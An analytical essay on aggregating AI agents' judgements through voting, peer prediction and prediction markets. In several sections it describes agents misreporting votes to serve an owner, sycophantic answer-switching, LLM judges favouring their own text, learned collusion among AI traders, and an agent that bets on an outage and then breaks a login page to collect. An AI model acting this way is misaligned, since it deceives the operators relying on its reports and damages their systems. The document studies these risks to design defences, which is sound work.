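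This requirement is hard for agents with the same training to meet. If they all share a misconception, there may be no dissenters and no agent that recognises the error. With repeated runs of one model, each run's prediction of the others' answers is also a forecast of the model's own behaviour. If the model says yes in 65% of runs and predicts 75%, the rule picks no; if it predicts 55%, the rule picks yes. The result then depends on how accurately the model predicts its own answers, which is unrelated to the facts about Pennsylvania.

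### Surprisingly popular answers from language models

Ai and colleagues tested the rule with groups of four models. They estimated the expected shares from how often the models agreed with one another across a whole dataset, rather than asking the models for predictions. The table shows results for the strongest group, which included GPT-4o.

| Rule | UltraFeedback (choosing the better AI reply) | MMLU (general knowledge) | ARMMAN (maternal health) |
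|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.21% | 89.32% | 85.24% |
| Surprisingly popular | 72.25% | 88.26% | 84.60% |
| Inverse surprisingly popular | 73.26% | 90.01% | 85.78% |

Ai and colleagues argue that the results are weak because the surprisingly popular rule corrects a bias found in human crowds that is weaker in capable models. The task also seems to matter. Across 16 combinations of stronger and weaker models, the rule beat majority voting 15 times on UltraFeedback and never on MMLU.

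The paper also introduces the inverse rule, which can give a different result from the surprisingly popular rule. Suppose two of four agents always answer yes/no questions correctly and the other two guess. When both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied. The surprisingly popular rule picks the guessers' answer, because the two accurate agents always match and their agreement is therefore unsurprising. The inverse rule instead calculates how the other agents would be expected to answer if each agent had answered differently. The accurate pair's agreement then counts in favour of their answer, and the rule picks it.

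Like Dawid-Skene estimation, however, the inverse rule can treat agreement between copies as evidence of accuracy. If the matching pair were two copies of one guessing model, the rule would still choose their answer. Ai and colleagues also tested the methods on 13,886 MMLU questions for which at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong option. Majority voting scored 17.2%, the inverse rule 18.7%, and weights based on estimated accuracy 24.8%.

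In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used the Bayesian truth serum to train a model. For each true/false question, the model produced a group of responses while a user pressed it to accept a view. Each response contained an answer and a prediction of how the group would answer, and its truth-serum score was the training reward. The share of answers that the model changed under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

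Repeated samples from one model meet the assumption of shared starting beliefs almost automatically. But Mytsyk and colleagues point out that the scheme then recovers the model's own belief, not the correct answer. Accuracy could rise because the model could already produce many correct answers but was abandoning them for ones that would please the user. The same training would not reward it for correcting a mistaken belief.

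The improvement disappeared without the reward for good predictions, perhaps because the model could then freely submit predictions that made its answers look surprising. A simpler scheme called Peer Truth Serum, which asks for no predictions and gives larger rewards for rarer answers, also worked, but two versions of a truth serum designed for small groups did not. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the extra reward for rare answers causes the improvement, but they compared only four schemes on one dataset.

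### Self-resolving markets

For questions that would suit a prediction market but have no outcome to settle it, an operator can use a later forecast as the outcome. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have agents report in turn, with some chance that the market ends after each report. All but a few agents then receive a payment based on how close they came to the final forecast. If an agent reported p and the final forecast is q, its penalty is

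−(q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)).

This is the logarithmic score the agent would expect if q were the true probability. The final forecaster has seen the earlier reports as well as its own evidence, so its forecast should be a reasonable stand-in for the truth.

In the earlier example, three agents' separate evidence moves the forecast from 50% to 70%, 84% and finally 93%. The agent that reported 70% receives a penalty of 0.42, compared with 0.69 if it had left the forecast at 50%. It gains from revealing its evidence because the later agents' evidence points the same way.

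Agents with the same training and sources would break this scheme. If the later agents have nothing to add and repeat the current forecast, the first agent's report is scored against itself. Its penalty is then 0.61 if it reports 70%, but only 0.06 if it reports 99%. The scheme therefore needs later agents with enough evidence of their own to contradict an exaggerated report. They also have to use that evidence well, which many of the language models in Galanis's market experiments failed to do.

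*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) argues that self-resolving markets are a sequential form of peer prediction. It also questions ordinary markets that settle on their own closing price, since a contract whose value depends only on its price is a bubble. Researchers settled a market about scientific replications this way because the replications were taking too long. The market's prices had correctly predicted 75% of the outcomes, but this isn't evidence that the method works, because the traders had expected to be paid according to the real results.

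### Hubinger's market making

For questions that nobody can check, *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) instead proposes having a model predict what a person would conclude after hearing all the relevant arguments. The model predicts the probability that the person will answer yes at the end of the process. A second model, the adversary, shows the person an argument chosen to shift that prediction as far as possible. The first model then updates its prediction, and the two repeat these steps until the prediction stops moving.

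Suppose the predictor gives a 60% chance that a manager will judge the new design worth the effort. The adversary points out that many customers can't find the payment page, and the prediction falls to 30%. The adversary then argues that the problem is easy to fix, which raises the prediction to 45%, and no further argument changes it. Training penalises the predictor for every step where its prediction was far from the manager's final judgement, so it should learn to predict 45% at the start. The operator then keeps the predictor and discards the adversary.

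The predictor is like a market maker quoting a price, and the adversary is like a trader who can influence the event. If a "yes" contract costs 60 cents, a "no" contract costs 40 cents. A trader who knows an argument that lowers the chance of "yes" to 30% can buy "no" and expect 70 cents back. A stable price therefore suggests that no trader has such an argument left.

The method can fail because a person can stop changing their mind and still be wrong. Hubinger accepts that some false arguments might remain more convincing than any true one, even after every rebuttal. He hopes the adversary could expose lies by questioning earlier versions of itself and inspecting their internal workings. He also tentatively expects the method to do somewhat better than a debate between two models, because it isn't limited to two positions.

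Commenters on the proposal doubted that the predictions would settle. In one of their examples, a person can look at only one coin at a time and has to estimate how many of a large number landed heads, counting each unseen coin as half a head. Every coin the adversary reveals moves the estimate by half a head. If the adversary always revealed every coin, the predictor would learn to give the right total at once, and the adversary would earn nothing. By revealing random coins only some of the time, it keeps the predictor uncertain and continues to earn. Hubinger replied that such an adversary takes account of how its own policy shapes the predictor, whereas his proposal requires a *myopic* adversary, which treats the predictor as fixed and maximises only its immediate reward. When a commenter asked how to train such a model, Hubinger suggested combining suitable training with tools that inspect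 the model's reasoning, but said it was unclear whether this would work.

Requiring the adversary to be myopic is also meant to stop it from giving out information in small pieces to collect more rewards. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), which applies market making to groups of language models, claims that agents that can't see past information can't scheme over the long term. But an agent can plan for future rewards without remembering the past, so removing its memory doesn't make it myopic in Hubinger's sense.

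Another dispute concerned long arguments. Suppose a person can add only two numbers at a time and wants the sum of a hundred numbers. In a debate, the two sides can keep halving the list to find where their totals differ, and after about seven halvings the person can check the disputed step. Market making seems to require showing the person all the numbers. Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the predictor's answers for each half, provided that those answers were already reliable. The critic objected that answers could then support one another in a circle, as when "2 + 5 = 8" justifies "8 − 5 = 2" and vice versa. Hubinger thought a person could in theory insist that every question rest on simpler ones, but the critic doubted that anyone could do so in practice.

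If the adversary and the predictor start from the same model, the adversary may not know the argument that would expose the predictor's mistake. The prediction would then stop changing because the models had run out of arguments, even though the person had not heard every argument.

### AI agents that settle markets

Even an ordinary prediction market needs someone to declare what happened. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) reports that the betting platform Polymarket relies on a system called UMA, in which a proposed outcome stands unless someone challenges it. About 1.5% of proposals are disputed. These go to a vote among holders of UMA's token, and voters judged wrong lose money. Since the vote itself decides what counts as wrong, this system also pays voters for agreeing with each other.

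Kota tested AI agents on 1,189 yes/no questions that the US exchange Kalshi had already resolved. Three models received the same search results for each question. They answered separately and then voted, either directly or after reading one another's reasoning and answering again.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT model alone | 82.34% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 82.42% |
| Llama-3.3-70B alone | 81.24% |
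| Majority vote | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by stated confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after deliberation | 76.11% |

The GPT model is GPT-5 nano in the paper's text but GPT-4o in its tables. The weighted vote got 12 more questions right than the best single model. Kota calls this gain significant but reports no test of it. The difference between the two kinds of vote was small enough that it could be due to chance.

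Deliberation did clearly worse than independent voting, but the counts don't support Kota's explanation that confident models talked others out of correct answers. After reading the other models' arguments, models changed 45 right answers to wrong ones and 43 wrong answers to right ones, a net loss of only two. Working backwards from these changes gives an accuracy of only 75% to 76% before the models read anything from one another, compared with 81% to 82% when they were tested alone. Most of the drop therefore happened before the deliberation, and a difference in the prompts might explain it.

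The models' errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69, so their three votes were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. All three gave the same wrong answer on about 114 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced about seven such cases. Unanimous answers were still right more often than split votes, 88.3% of the time compared with 57.8%. When the models were unanimous and their average confidence was above the median, they were right 97.9% of the time. An operator could automatically settle these cases, which made up 47% of the questions, and send the rest to a person.

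One of the shared errors concerned whether a budget bill that became law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The correct answer was yes, but all three models answered no because the search results implied cuts of about $825 billion without explicitly confirming that the bill had become law. If these models had settled the market, a trader who knew of this tendency would have profited by betting on no. Traders earn money by predicting what the settlers will declare, so a market that AI agents settle can reward other AI agents for sharing the settlers' mistakes.

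## Strategic votes and duplicated voters

An agent with an interest in the result can try to change it by misreporting its preferences, and its owner can try to do so by entering more copies of the agent.

Suppose five agents, each acting for a different team, rank three designs. Three prefer A>B>C and two prefer B>C>A. Under the Borda count, B wins with 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 points, against 3 × 2 = 6 for A. If one of the first three agents reports A>C>B instead, B loses a point and ties with A. Under alphabetical tie-breaking, A then wins, so the agent gets its favourite by falsely ranking its second choice last.

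This result isn't necessarily bad, since A beats both other designs head to head. But the tactic is risky if other agents use it too. If all three report A>C>B, and the other two report C>B>A to stop A, then C wins with 7 points to A's 6 and B's 2, even though all five agents prefer B to C.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is *strategy-proof* if no agent can ever gain by misreporting, where gaining means getting a winner that the agent truly ranks higher. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that no strategy-proof rule meets all of these conditions:

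- There are at least three options. With only two, majority voting is strategy-proof, because a vote for the option an agent likes less can only help that option.
- Every option can win. A rule that ignores C and holds a majority vote between A and B is strategy-proof, but C never wins, even if every agent ranks it first.
- Agents may submit any ranking. A rule can be strategy-proof if the options lie on a scale and agents always prefer options closer to their favourite.
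- The profile alone determines the winner, with no element of chance.
- There is no dictator. Copying one fixed agent's first choice is strategy-proof, because that agent gets its favourite by being honest and nobody else's report matters.

The theorem guarantees only that some profile gives some agent a reason to lie. It doesn't show how often such profiles occur or how hard they are to recognise. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) note in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* that the classic results also in effect assume that the manipulator knows exactly how everyone else will vote.

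### When agents have a reason to misreport

An AI agent has a reason to misreport only if it has a stake in the result. The stake may come from its owner's instructions, as with the contractor that earns money for each merged change. It could also come from training, since a model rewarded whenever a group adopts its answer could learn to rank its strongest rivals last.

The theorem concerns what agents want, so it is a poor guide to questions of fact. Majority voting is strategy-proof here because the contractor's agent can only accept or reject a change. This means the agent has no reason to hide which outcome it wants, but the company asked whether it believes the change is faulty. Because the agent wants the merge, it will vote to accept even a change that it believes is faulty. To get an honest answer, the company would have to stop paying per merge or reward the agent for accuracy.

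If one operator runs all the agents and each aims only for the right answer, no agent gains by deceiving the others, though any of them can still be wrong.

Even when agents share a goal, one can sometimes help the group by voting against its own evidence, as David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks pointed out in 1996. Suppose half of all code changes are good, three independent reviewers are each right 80% of the time, and a single objection blocks a merge. If all three vote according to their own evidence, the decision is right 75.2% of the time. If one of them always approves instead, this rises to 80%. That reviewer's objection would change the outcome only when the other two approve, and two approvals are stronger evidence than one objection.

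The voting threshold causes the problem. Under majority voting, a reviewer's vote matters only when the other two disagree with each other, so the reviewer does best to follow its own evidence. The group is then right 89.6% of the time.

### Judges that favour their own text

Language models can also favour their own answers without being told to. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average.

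| Model | Average place from its own ranking | Average place from the other seven | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

The first two columns follow from the published win rates and differences. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, mostly because they were good, since the other judges also put them near the top. Part of the 1.22 arises because a judge that moves its own answer up must move others down, which lowers those answers' average places. Without this effect, the average model raised its own answer by about 1.07 places.

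The bias had little effect on the combined ranking. With all eight judges counted, Sol came fourth and Claude Sonnet 5 fifth. If no model had ranked its own answers, these two would have swapped places, but the top three would have stayed the same. The study doesn't show which judges were right, because the doctors' review of the answers was incomplete.

Hiding which model wrote what doesn't remove the bias. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the models' names, the bias fell slightly, by 0.09 places. The models may be responding to style, since a model that writes in the way it considers best will like the result. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* by having ten models judge sets of story constraints that models had selected from a shared pool, so no model had written any of the text. Self-preference disappeared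 when the judges didn't know which model had made each selection. When the selections were labelled, judges raised the scores of those labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another model's, even when the labels were false.

A judge model may also favor its own outputs partly because it recognizes them. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a stronger preference for outputs that the judge identified as its own, especially in a coding test.

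Some earlier studies overstated how much judges favour their own answers. A judge that can't answer a question may also be unable to tell good answers from bad ones, so it sometimes picks its own wrong answer by chance. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) corrected for this by measuring how often a judge favoured another model's inferior answer in the same situation. On a test of helpfulness, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers a 37.6% chance of winning, only 4.9 percentage points more than it gave another model's inferior answers. When they reanalysed four earlier studies the same way, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On the helpfulness test, the remaining bias grew with model size, from 4.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 11.9 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

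In the medical study, Sol ranked its own answers 1.7 on average. A judge that ranked the eight answers at random would put its own at 4.5 on average, so uncertainty can't explain Sol's result. Uncertainty might explain the small bias of the two Qwen models, because their answers were the weakest and random errors would tend to move them up the ranking.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models using pairs of answers that two other models had scored almost equally. More capable models were often more biased toward their own answers. Having judges compare the answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. But scoring criteria alone may not be enough, because the bias in the medical study was about the same with or without them.

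A biased judge may sincerely prefer its own text, so a strategy-proof rule wouldn't help. Ignoring each agent's ranking of its own draft is simpler, but an agent with a stake in the result can still rank its strongest rivals last. To prevent that, an operator can split the agents into two groups at random and let one group choose among the other's drafts. No agent can then affect its own draft's chances, but half the time the best draft belongs to the voting group and so can't win.

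### Can AI agents find a profitable lie?

To manipulate a vote, an agent also has to work out which false ballot would help. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* tests this ability with 600 small elections. In each one, the model receives its assigned preferences, the ballots of four other voters and the voting rule, which is plurality, Borda, approval, instant-runoff or Copeland. There are three to five options, so the model can submit at most 120 rankings or 32 sets of approvals. A program tries them all to check whether any would give the model a better result than its sincere ballot.

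The model can gain by lying in exactly half the elections. The other half test whether it lies when it has nothing to gain. The test uses four different prompts, which tell the model either to vote sincerely, to get the best result it can, to remember that honest voting is important, or to act as an expert in social choice. The paper gives baselines but no results for language models. A random ballot succeeds in 22% of the elections where lying can help, so a model would have to beat that rate to show skill.

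The closest measured rates come from matching, where a procedure pairs the members of two groups by how they rank each other. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) assigned GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash roles such as five job seekers applying to five companies. Every agent knew everyone's true preferences.

Under *deferred acceptance*, each job seeker applies to companies in the order of its reported ranking, and each company provisionally keeps the best applicant so far. Job seekers can't gain by lying about their ranking. The models reported truthfully 95% of the time, compared with about 55% for people in a similar experiment. In a variant where lying can help, the models were truthful 87% of the time and people about 70%.

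The models also misreported often under the Boston mechanism, which rewards lying, and almost never under *random serial dictatorship*, in which agents take turns in random order to choose from what is left. But under top trading cycles, another strategy-proof procedure, Gemini was typically truthful only 70% to 90% of the time. Agents may therefore lie by mistake even when a strategy-proof rule gives them no reason to. GPT-5.2 ran with reasoning switched off, and models that reason first might lie more skilfully or misreport less often when lying can't help them.

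Holliday and colleagues studied which voting rules are hardest to exploit. They trained more than 100,000 simple neural networks, not language models, to vote strategically in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 options. They gave each network its own voter's preferences but only partial information about the other voters' preferences, such as which option would win each head-to-head vote.

The networks easily learned to manipulate the Borda count. They did much worse against instant-runoff voting, although a manipulator with full information could gain quite a lot by manipulating it. Overall, the rules most resistant to manipulation were *Minimax*, which picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, and *Split Cycle*, which ignores the narrowest majority in each cycle and picks an option that no remaining majority defeats. Both elect a Condorcet winner whenever there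 is one.

In the benchmark for language models, by contrast, random ballots succeed more often under instant-runoff voting (29.9%) than under Borda (12.8%). These figures cover only elections where a voter can gain by lying, so they don't measure how often this happens or how easily a voter with partial information could find a lie that works. An operator that expects strategic voting still has good reason to avoid Borda.

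### Ways around the theorem

Each escape from the theorem gives up one of its conditions or makes manipulation harder in practice.

The median is strategy-proof when the options lie on a single scale. Conitzer and colleagues describe a rater who would give an AI response a 3 when two others would give it a 6. If the operator averages the ratings, the first rater can lower the result from 5 to 4.3 by reporting 1 instead of 3. The median is 6 whatever that rater reports. Using any other fixed position in the sorted list, such as the second highest rating, is also strategy-proof, so a cautious operator can choose one that gives more weight to warnings.

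Taking the median removes the incentive to lie only if each agent wants the result to be as close as possible to its own rating. An agent that believes a bug is serious but wants the change merged will still report a low severity. With three agents, though, a single false report can't move the median outside the range of the other two. There is also no obvious way to apply the method to a list of unrelated options.

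Another way to prevent strategic voting is to choose an agent at random and adopt its first choice. An agent then has no reason to name anything but its favourite, because its report matters only if it is chosen, and then it alone decides the result. However, the group is no more accurate than its average member. Nine independent reviewers that are each right 90% of the time would give the right answer 90% of the time under this rule, compared with 99.9% under majority voting.

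The operator could instead pick two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. This is also strategy-proof and benefits from having more voters, but the best option is often not one of the two picked. With ten options, even one that beats all the others head to head has only a one in five chance of winning.

A third approach is to use a rule that makes profitable lies hard to compute. One example is *Nanson's method*, which repeatedly removes every option with a below-average Borda score. Finding a ballot that elects a chosen option under this method is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case as the number of options grows. But typical cases can still be easy. Holliday and colleagues' networks learned to manipulate Nanson's method profitably in two of the three kinds of election they simulated. With five options, an agent that can run code can try all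 120 rankings.

Keeping ballots secret until everyone has voted is easier, and Conitzer and colleagues note that voters who lack information about others' preferences may have less incentive to manipulate. Secrecy may protect less against AI agents than against people, because an agent could run copies of the other voters' models to predict their votes.

### Duplicated voters

An owner can copy an AI agent at almost no cost. Suppose three agents with different owners review a change, and only a contractor's agent votes to accept it. The change fails by two votes to one. If the contractor enters three copies of its agent, the change passes by three votes to two. If every owner does this, the owner who can pay for the most runs decides the outcome.

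The problem comes from treating all agents equally, which doesn't necessarily treat their owners equally. Equal treatment of voters is one of the main arguments for majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kenneth May's 1952 proof that, for two options, majority rule is the only rule that accepts every possible combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie.

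Strategy-proof rules don't stop an owner from gaining influence by duplicating an agent. If three agents rate a bug's severity as 2, 3 and 9, the median is 3, but it becomes 9 if the owner of the third agent adds two copies. If the operator instead picks an agent at random to decide the result, the two copies raise that owner's chance of deciding it from one in three to three in five.

A rule is *false-name-proof* if no one can gain by casting extra votes under other identities. Conitzer showed in 2008 that if such a rule must also treat the options alike and never leave anyone worse off for voting, the best it can do with two options is to follow a unanimous vote and otherwise toss a fair coin. With more than two options, the best rule draws a pair at random and applies the same procedure to that pair. If nine independent reviewers are each right 90% of the time, the two-option rule is right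 only 69.4% of the time, so the company would do better to trust a single reviewer.

A company that doesn't need to treat "merge" and "reject" alike can instead merge a change only when nobody objects. Extra copies then have no effect, because one objection is enough to block a change and no number of approvals can overrule it. But any owner can block any change, and nine honest reviewers who are each 90% accurate would let through only 39% of good changes.

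### Defences against copies

Most practical defences limit who can vote instead of relying on the voting rule. An operator can require each agent to prove who owns it, for example by accepting votes only from accounts linked to verified companies. This stops the contractor from inventing independent reviewers, unless it can set up other companies or pay existing ones to vote for it. Checking which model an agent runs wouldn't be enough, because unrelated owners may rent the same model.

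Once the operator knows who owns each agent, it can give each owner one vote to divide among its agents. The contractor's three copies then count for a third of a vote each, and the change again fails by two votes to one. This works well when owners of equal standing have conflicting interests, but it can waste evidence on questions of fact. Giving owners equal weight makes little sense if one runs five agents that have each examined different server logs and another runs a single agent that has read only a summary.

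An operator that can't identify owners can discount agents whose errors are correlated, so that three identical copies count as one vote. But an owner can disguise copies by adding random mistakes to their answers. The owner could also have them answer independently on ordinary questions and vote together only when it cares about the result.

Such discounts also affect honest owners who happen to use the same model. This is reasonable when the vote is on a question of fact, because their agents probably add little to one another's evidence. It is unfair when the vote settles a conflict of interests, since two teams that want the same thing should still have two votes.

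Charging a fee for each agent also makes copying less attractive. If the contractor would gain $100 from a merge and needs two extra copies to win, a fee of more than $50 per copy removes the profit. Honest owners would pay the fee too, and those with little at stake might stop voting.

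## Manipulated markets and markets that make decisions

An agent can try to influence a decision by trading in the market that determines it. Suppose a company will delay a release if a prediction market puts the chance of a broken login page above 50%. A contractor paid for each merged change could have its agent bet that the page won't break, to keep the market's estimate below 50%. These bets would lose money on average, but the contractor might accept the loss to avoid a delay.

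### How a manipulator could improve accuracy

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) argues that a trader who tries to manipulate a market's price can make it more accurate. On average, the manipulator loses money to the traders who correct the price, and the prospect of this profit gives traders a reason to look for better information.

In the earlier LMSR example, an agent that put the chance of a break at 70% expected to gain $8.2 by moving the price from 0.50 to 0.70. If a manipulator had first pushed the price down to 0.30, the agent would have expected to gain $33.9 by moving it to 0.70.

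But correcting a price doesn't always require new evidence. Suppose reading the server logs would change anyone's estimate from 50% to either 70% or 30%, with equal probability. An agent that hasn't read them, but knows that a manipulator pushed the price to 0.30, can move it back to 0.50 and expect a profit of $8.7. Reading the logs first raises the expected profit to $16.9, so reading them is worth $8.2, the same as without a manipulator.

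Manipulation makes evidence more valuable when traders can't tell a manipulator's trades from informed ones. If they were sure that nobody was manipulating the market, they would take a fall to 0.30 as a sign that somebody had read the logs, and they wouldn't read them again. Once they suspect manipulation, they can profit by checking the logs. Similarly, in Hanson and Oprea's model, the other traders don't know what price the manipulator wants, and greater uncertainty about this can raise the average accuracy of the price.

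In the blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson accepts that a manipulator's purchase raises the price if everyone else's actions stay the same. But he argues that the possibility of manipulation changes what others do, and that this makes prices more accurate on average.

### Do AI traders meet the conditions?

The argument works only if some traders have evidence or can get it. Copies of one model that have read the same documents have little evidence they can use to correct a price, and *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that they may also share errors. In Begin and colleagues' markets, where the honest agents had no further evidence to find, adding hostile agents lowered accuracy.

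Galanis tested something close to manipulation by opening some markets at 0.30 or 0.70 instead of 0.50. The opening price had no detectable effect on average, but it mattered at the hardest level, where the traders usually failed to work out the answer. Nobody kept pushing the price in these markets, so a persistent manipulator might do more harm.

The informed traders also need enough money. At b = 100, a manipulator with $195 can push the price from 0.70 to 0.10. Restoring it costs $110, so an informed agent with $20 could raise it only to 0.26. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, found that well-funded manipulators can destroy the accuracy of a laboratory market. In another laboratory study, *Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?*, some traders tried to mislead people who were forecasting from the prices, but there was no evidence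 that the forecasts got worse.

In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of traders that follow simple rules. A rich trader with a biased estimate moved the price in proportion to its share of the market's money. The distortion was temporary, but it lasted longer when the other traders learned slowly or followed the price. An operator could limit how much each owner may bet, though an owner might evade the limit by entering copies of its agent under other names.

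Finally, traders must suspect manipulation. An operator can warn AI agents about it, but the warning helps only if the agents have their own estimates to compare with the price. Traders like the World Cup forecasters, which mostly seemed to restate the betting odds, would follow a manipulated price instead of correcting it.

### Small pushes in 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested manipulation on Manifold, a platform where people trade with a play currency that they could, at the time, convert into charitable donations. They randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups, then raised the price by five percentage points in one group, lowered it by five in another, and left the third alone.

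The pushes created a gap of about 10 points between the raised and lowered prices. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Automated trading programs did much of the trading on Manifold, and they didn't undo the pushes either.

Markets with more traders recovered faster. In the first week, the gap shrank by 33% in markets with more than the median number of traders and by 17% in the others. It shrank by 47% for questions that also appeared on Metaculus and by 23% for the rest, though this difference could be due to chance. An outside forecast may help because traders then have less need to treat the price as evidence. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, traders who simply adopted the market price as their own estimate never corrected it.

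They repeated the experiment with four-point pushes in 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars. The average push cost about $16. Prices seemed to recover faster than in the main experiment, but a gap remained on each of the six days with complete data.

These results contradict the common view that other traders quickly undo any manipulation. They don't refute Hanson and Oprea, because Rasooly and Rozzi measured the effect of particular trades and didn't test whether expecting manipulation makes prices more accurate overall. The traders also had little reason to suspect a push of five points, which could easily look like a response to news. Still, five points would be enough to change the decision of a company that uses 50% as its threshold for delaying a release and sees a price of 0.52. The company needs this particular price to be right, so better average accuracy across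 many markets would help it little.

### Traders that learn to hold back

Prices can become less informative even when no trader tries to distort them. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a financial market in which a few AI traders know what an asset is worth. Other traders place random orders, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the total of all orders. Large orders from the AI traders reveal what they know and move the price against them. The AI traders would earn more as a group if they all placed smaller orders, but each could then gain by placing larger ones.

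The AI traders used *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of how profitable each action has been in each situation. The algorithm usually picks the action with the best record and occasionally tries another at random. Without communicating, the traders learned to earn more than they would under competition, in two different ways:

- When prices clearly reflected the informed traders' orders, the algorithms traded cautiously but switched to aggressive trading after a large price movement. This punished any trader that broke ranks.
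- When random orders obscured the signal, an aggressive order sometimes made a large loss by bad luck. The algorithm then stopped trying such orders, so it never discovered that they were profitable on average.

In both cases, prices revealed less about the asset's value. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion because the word implies a secret agreement and the traders had none. This is a fair objection to the word, but it doesn't change the finding about prices.

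The simulations show that agents trained to maximize profit can learn to withhold information without being told to. Whether withholding is profitable depends on the market's design. Under the LMSR, the traders' total expected profit is highest when the closing price equals their combined estimate, so a group that included every trader would expect to earn less by keeping the price inaccurate.

It is less clear whether language models would learn such behaviour. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) copied running markets, forced one agent in each copy to deviate from its usual behaviour and checked whether its rival punished it. They trained a small Qwen3 model for profit by having it trade against copies of itself. In one market, the traders earned about 1.15 times the competitive profit, as much as a cartel would. But each trader ordered an amount equal to the asset's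 value, did the same when trading alone, and never reacted when its rival was forced to deviate.

In a separate price-setting game, the same model learned to match price cuts by training against a rival that undercut it. In four of nine training runs, this made a 10% cut unprofitable. Small language models can therefore learn to punish rivals, at least in a simple game. GPT-5.5, which had no special training for these markets, traded at close to the competitive level.

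Experiments with untrained models also suggest that collusion depends on the setting. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) reports that language-model sellers colluded more when they could talk to one another and less under regulatory oversight. But *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that markets of language models don't reliably reach the competitive price anyway, so an unusual price is weak evidence of collusion. None of these experiments trained a large language model to profit from a prediction market.

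### Betting on an event the trader can cause

A trader that can influence the event can profit more easily. Suppose the market gives the login page a 10% chance of breaking, and one trader is an agent with permission to change the live code. At b = 100, it can spend $220 on "yes" contracts, which moves the price to 0.90. It then breaks the page and collects $439, for a profit of about $220. The final price was accurate, but the company has paid the agent for causing an outage.

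The same incentive can also encourage repairs. If the page is likely to break, an agent could bet that it won't and then fix the fault. A company could therefore let agents with access to the code bet only on success, though it would lose some of their warnings. It could also limit the possible winnings, but even a small amount may be enough to motivate an agent that loses nothing by causing damage. Dou and colleagues' algorithms could only place orders, so their simulations didn't test whether training on profit leads to sabotage.

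### Decision markets

In a *decision market*, traders price the outcome of each possible action, and a decision maker uses the prices to choose an action. Suppose a company has two fixes for its login errors, A and B, and opens a market on whether each would stop the errors within a week. It uses the fix with the higher price and settles the bets on that fix according to whether the errors stop in that time. It cancels the bets on the other fix and returns the money, because nobody will find out whether that fix would have worked.

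In 2000 Hanson proposed *futarchy*, a system of government built on this idea. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and the government would adopt the policies that market prices indicated would raise it. Demand for such forecasts has been low so far. An essay in the magazine Asterisk (2026) reports that Metaculus has tried questions about what would happen if a given policy went ahead, but the people who might use the answers haven't adopted them.

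Cancelling the bets on the unused action can make dishonest trading profitable. Suppose an agent knows that fix A has a 75% chance of working and fix B an 80% chance. The prices are 0.50 for A and 0.80 for B. If the agent honestly moves A's price to 0.75, the company still uses B and cancels the agent's bet, so the agent earns nothing.

Suppose the agent also pushes B's price down to 0.74. The company then uses A, and the agent's bet on A has an expected profit of $13.1 at b = 100. Its bets against B cost nothing because the company cancels them. Another trader could restore B's price to 0.80, but would expect to earn only $1. The agent has made the company choose the worse fix, although it has no preference between the fixes themselves. As with strategic voting, a false report was more profitable than an honest one.

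Yiling Chen and colleagues proved in 2011 that a decision market can guarantee that honest trading is most profitable only if every action has some chance of being chosen, whatever the prices. The company could choose at random, with a 95% chance of using the fix with the higher price and a 5% chance of using the other. It would then divide each trader's gain or loss by the probability of the fix it used, so gains and losses would be 20 times as large if it used the less likely fix.

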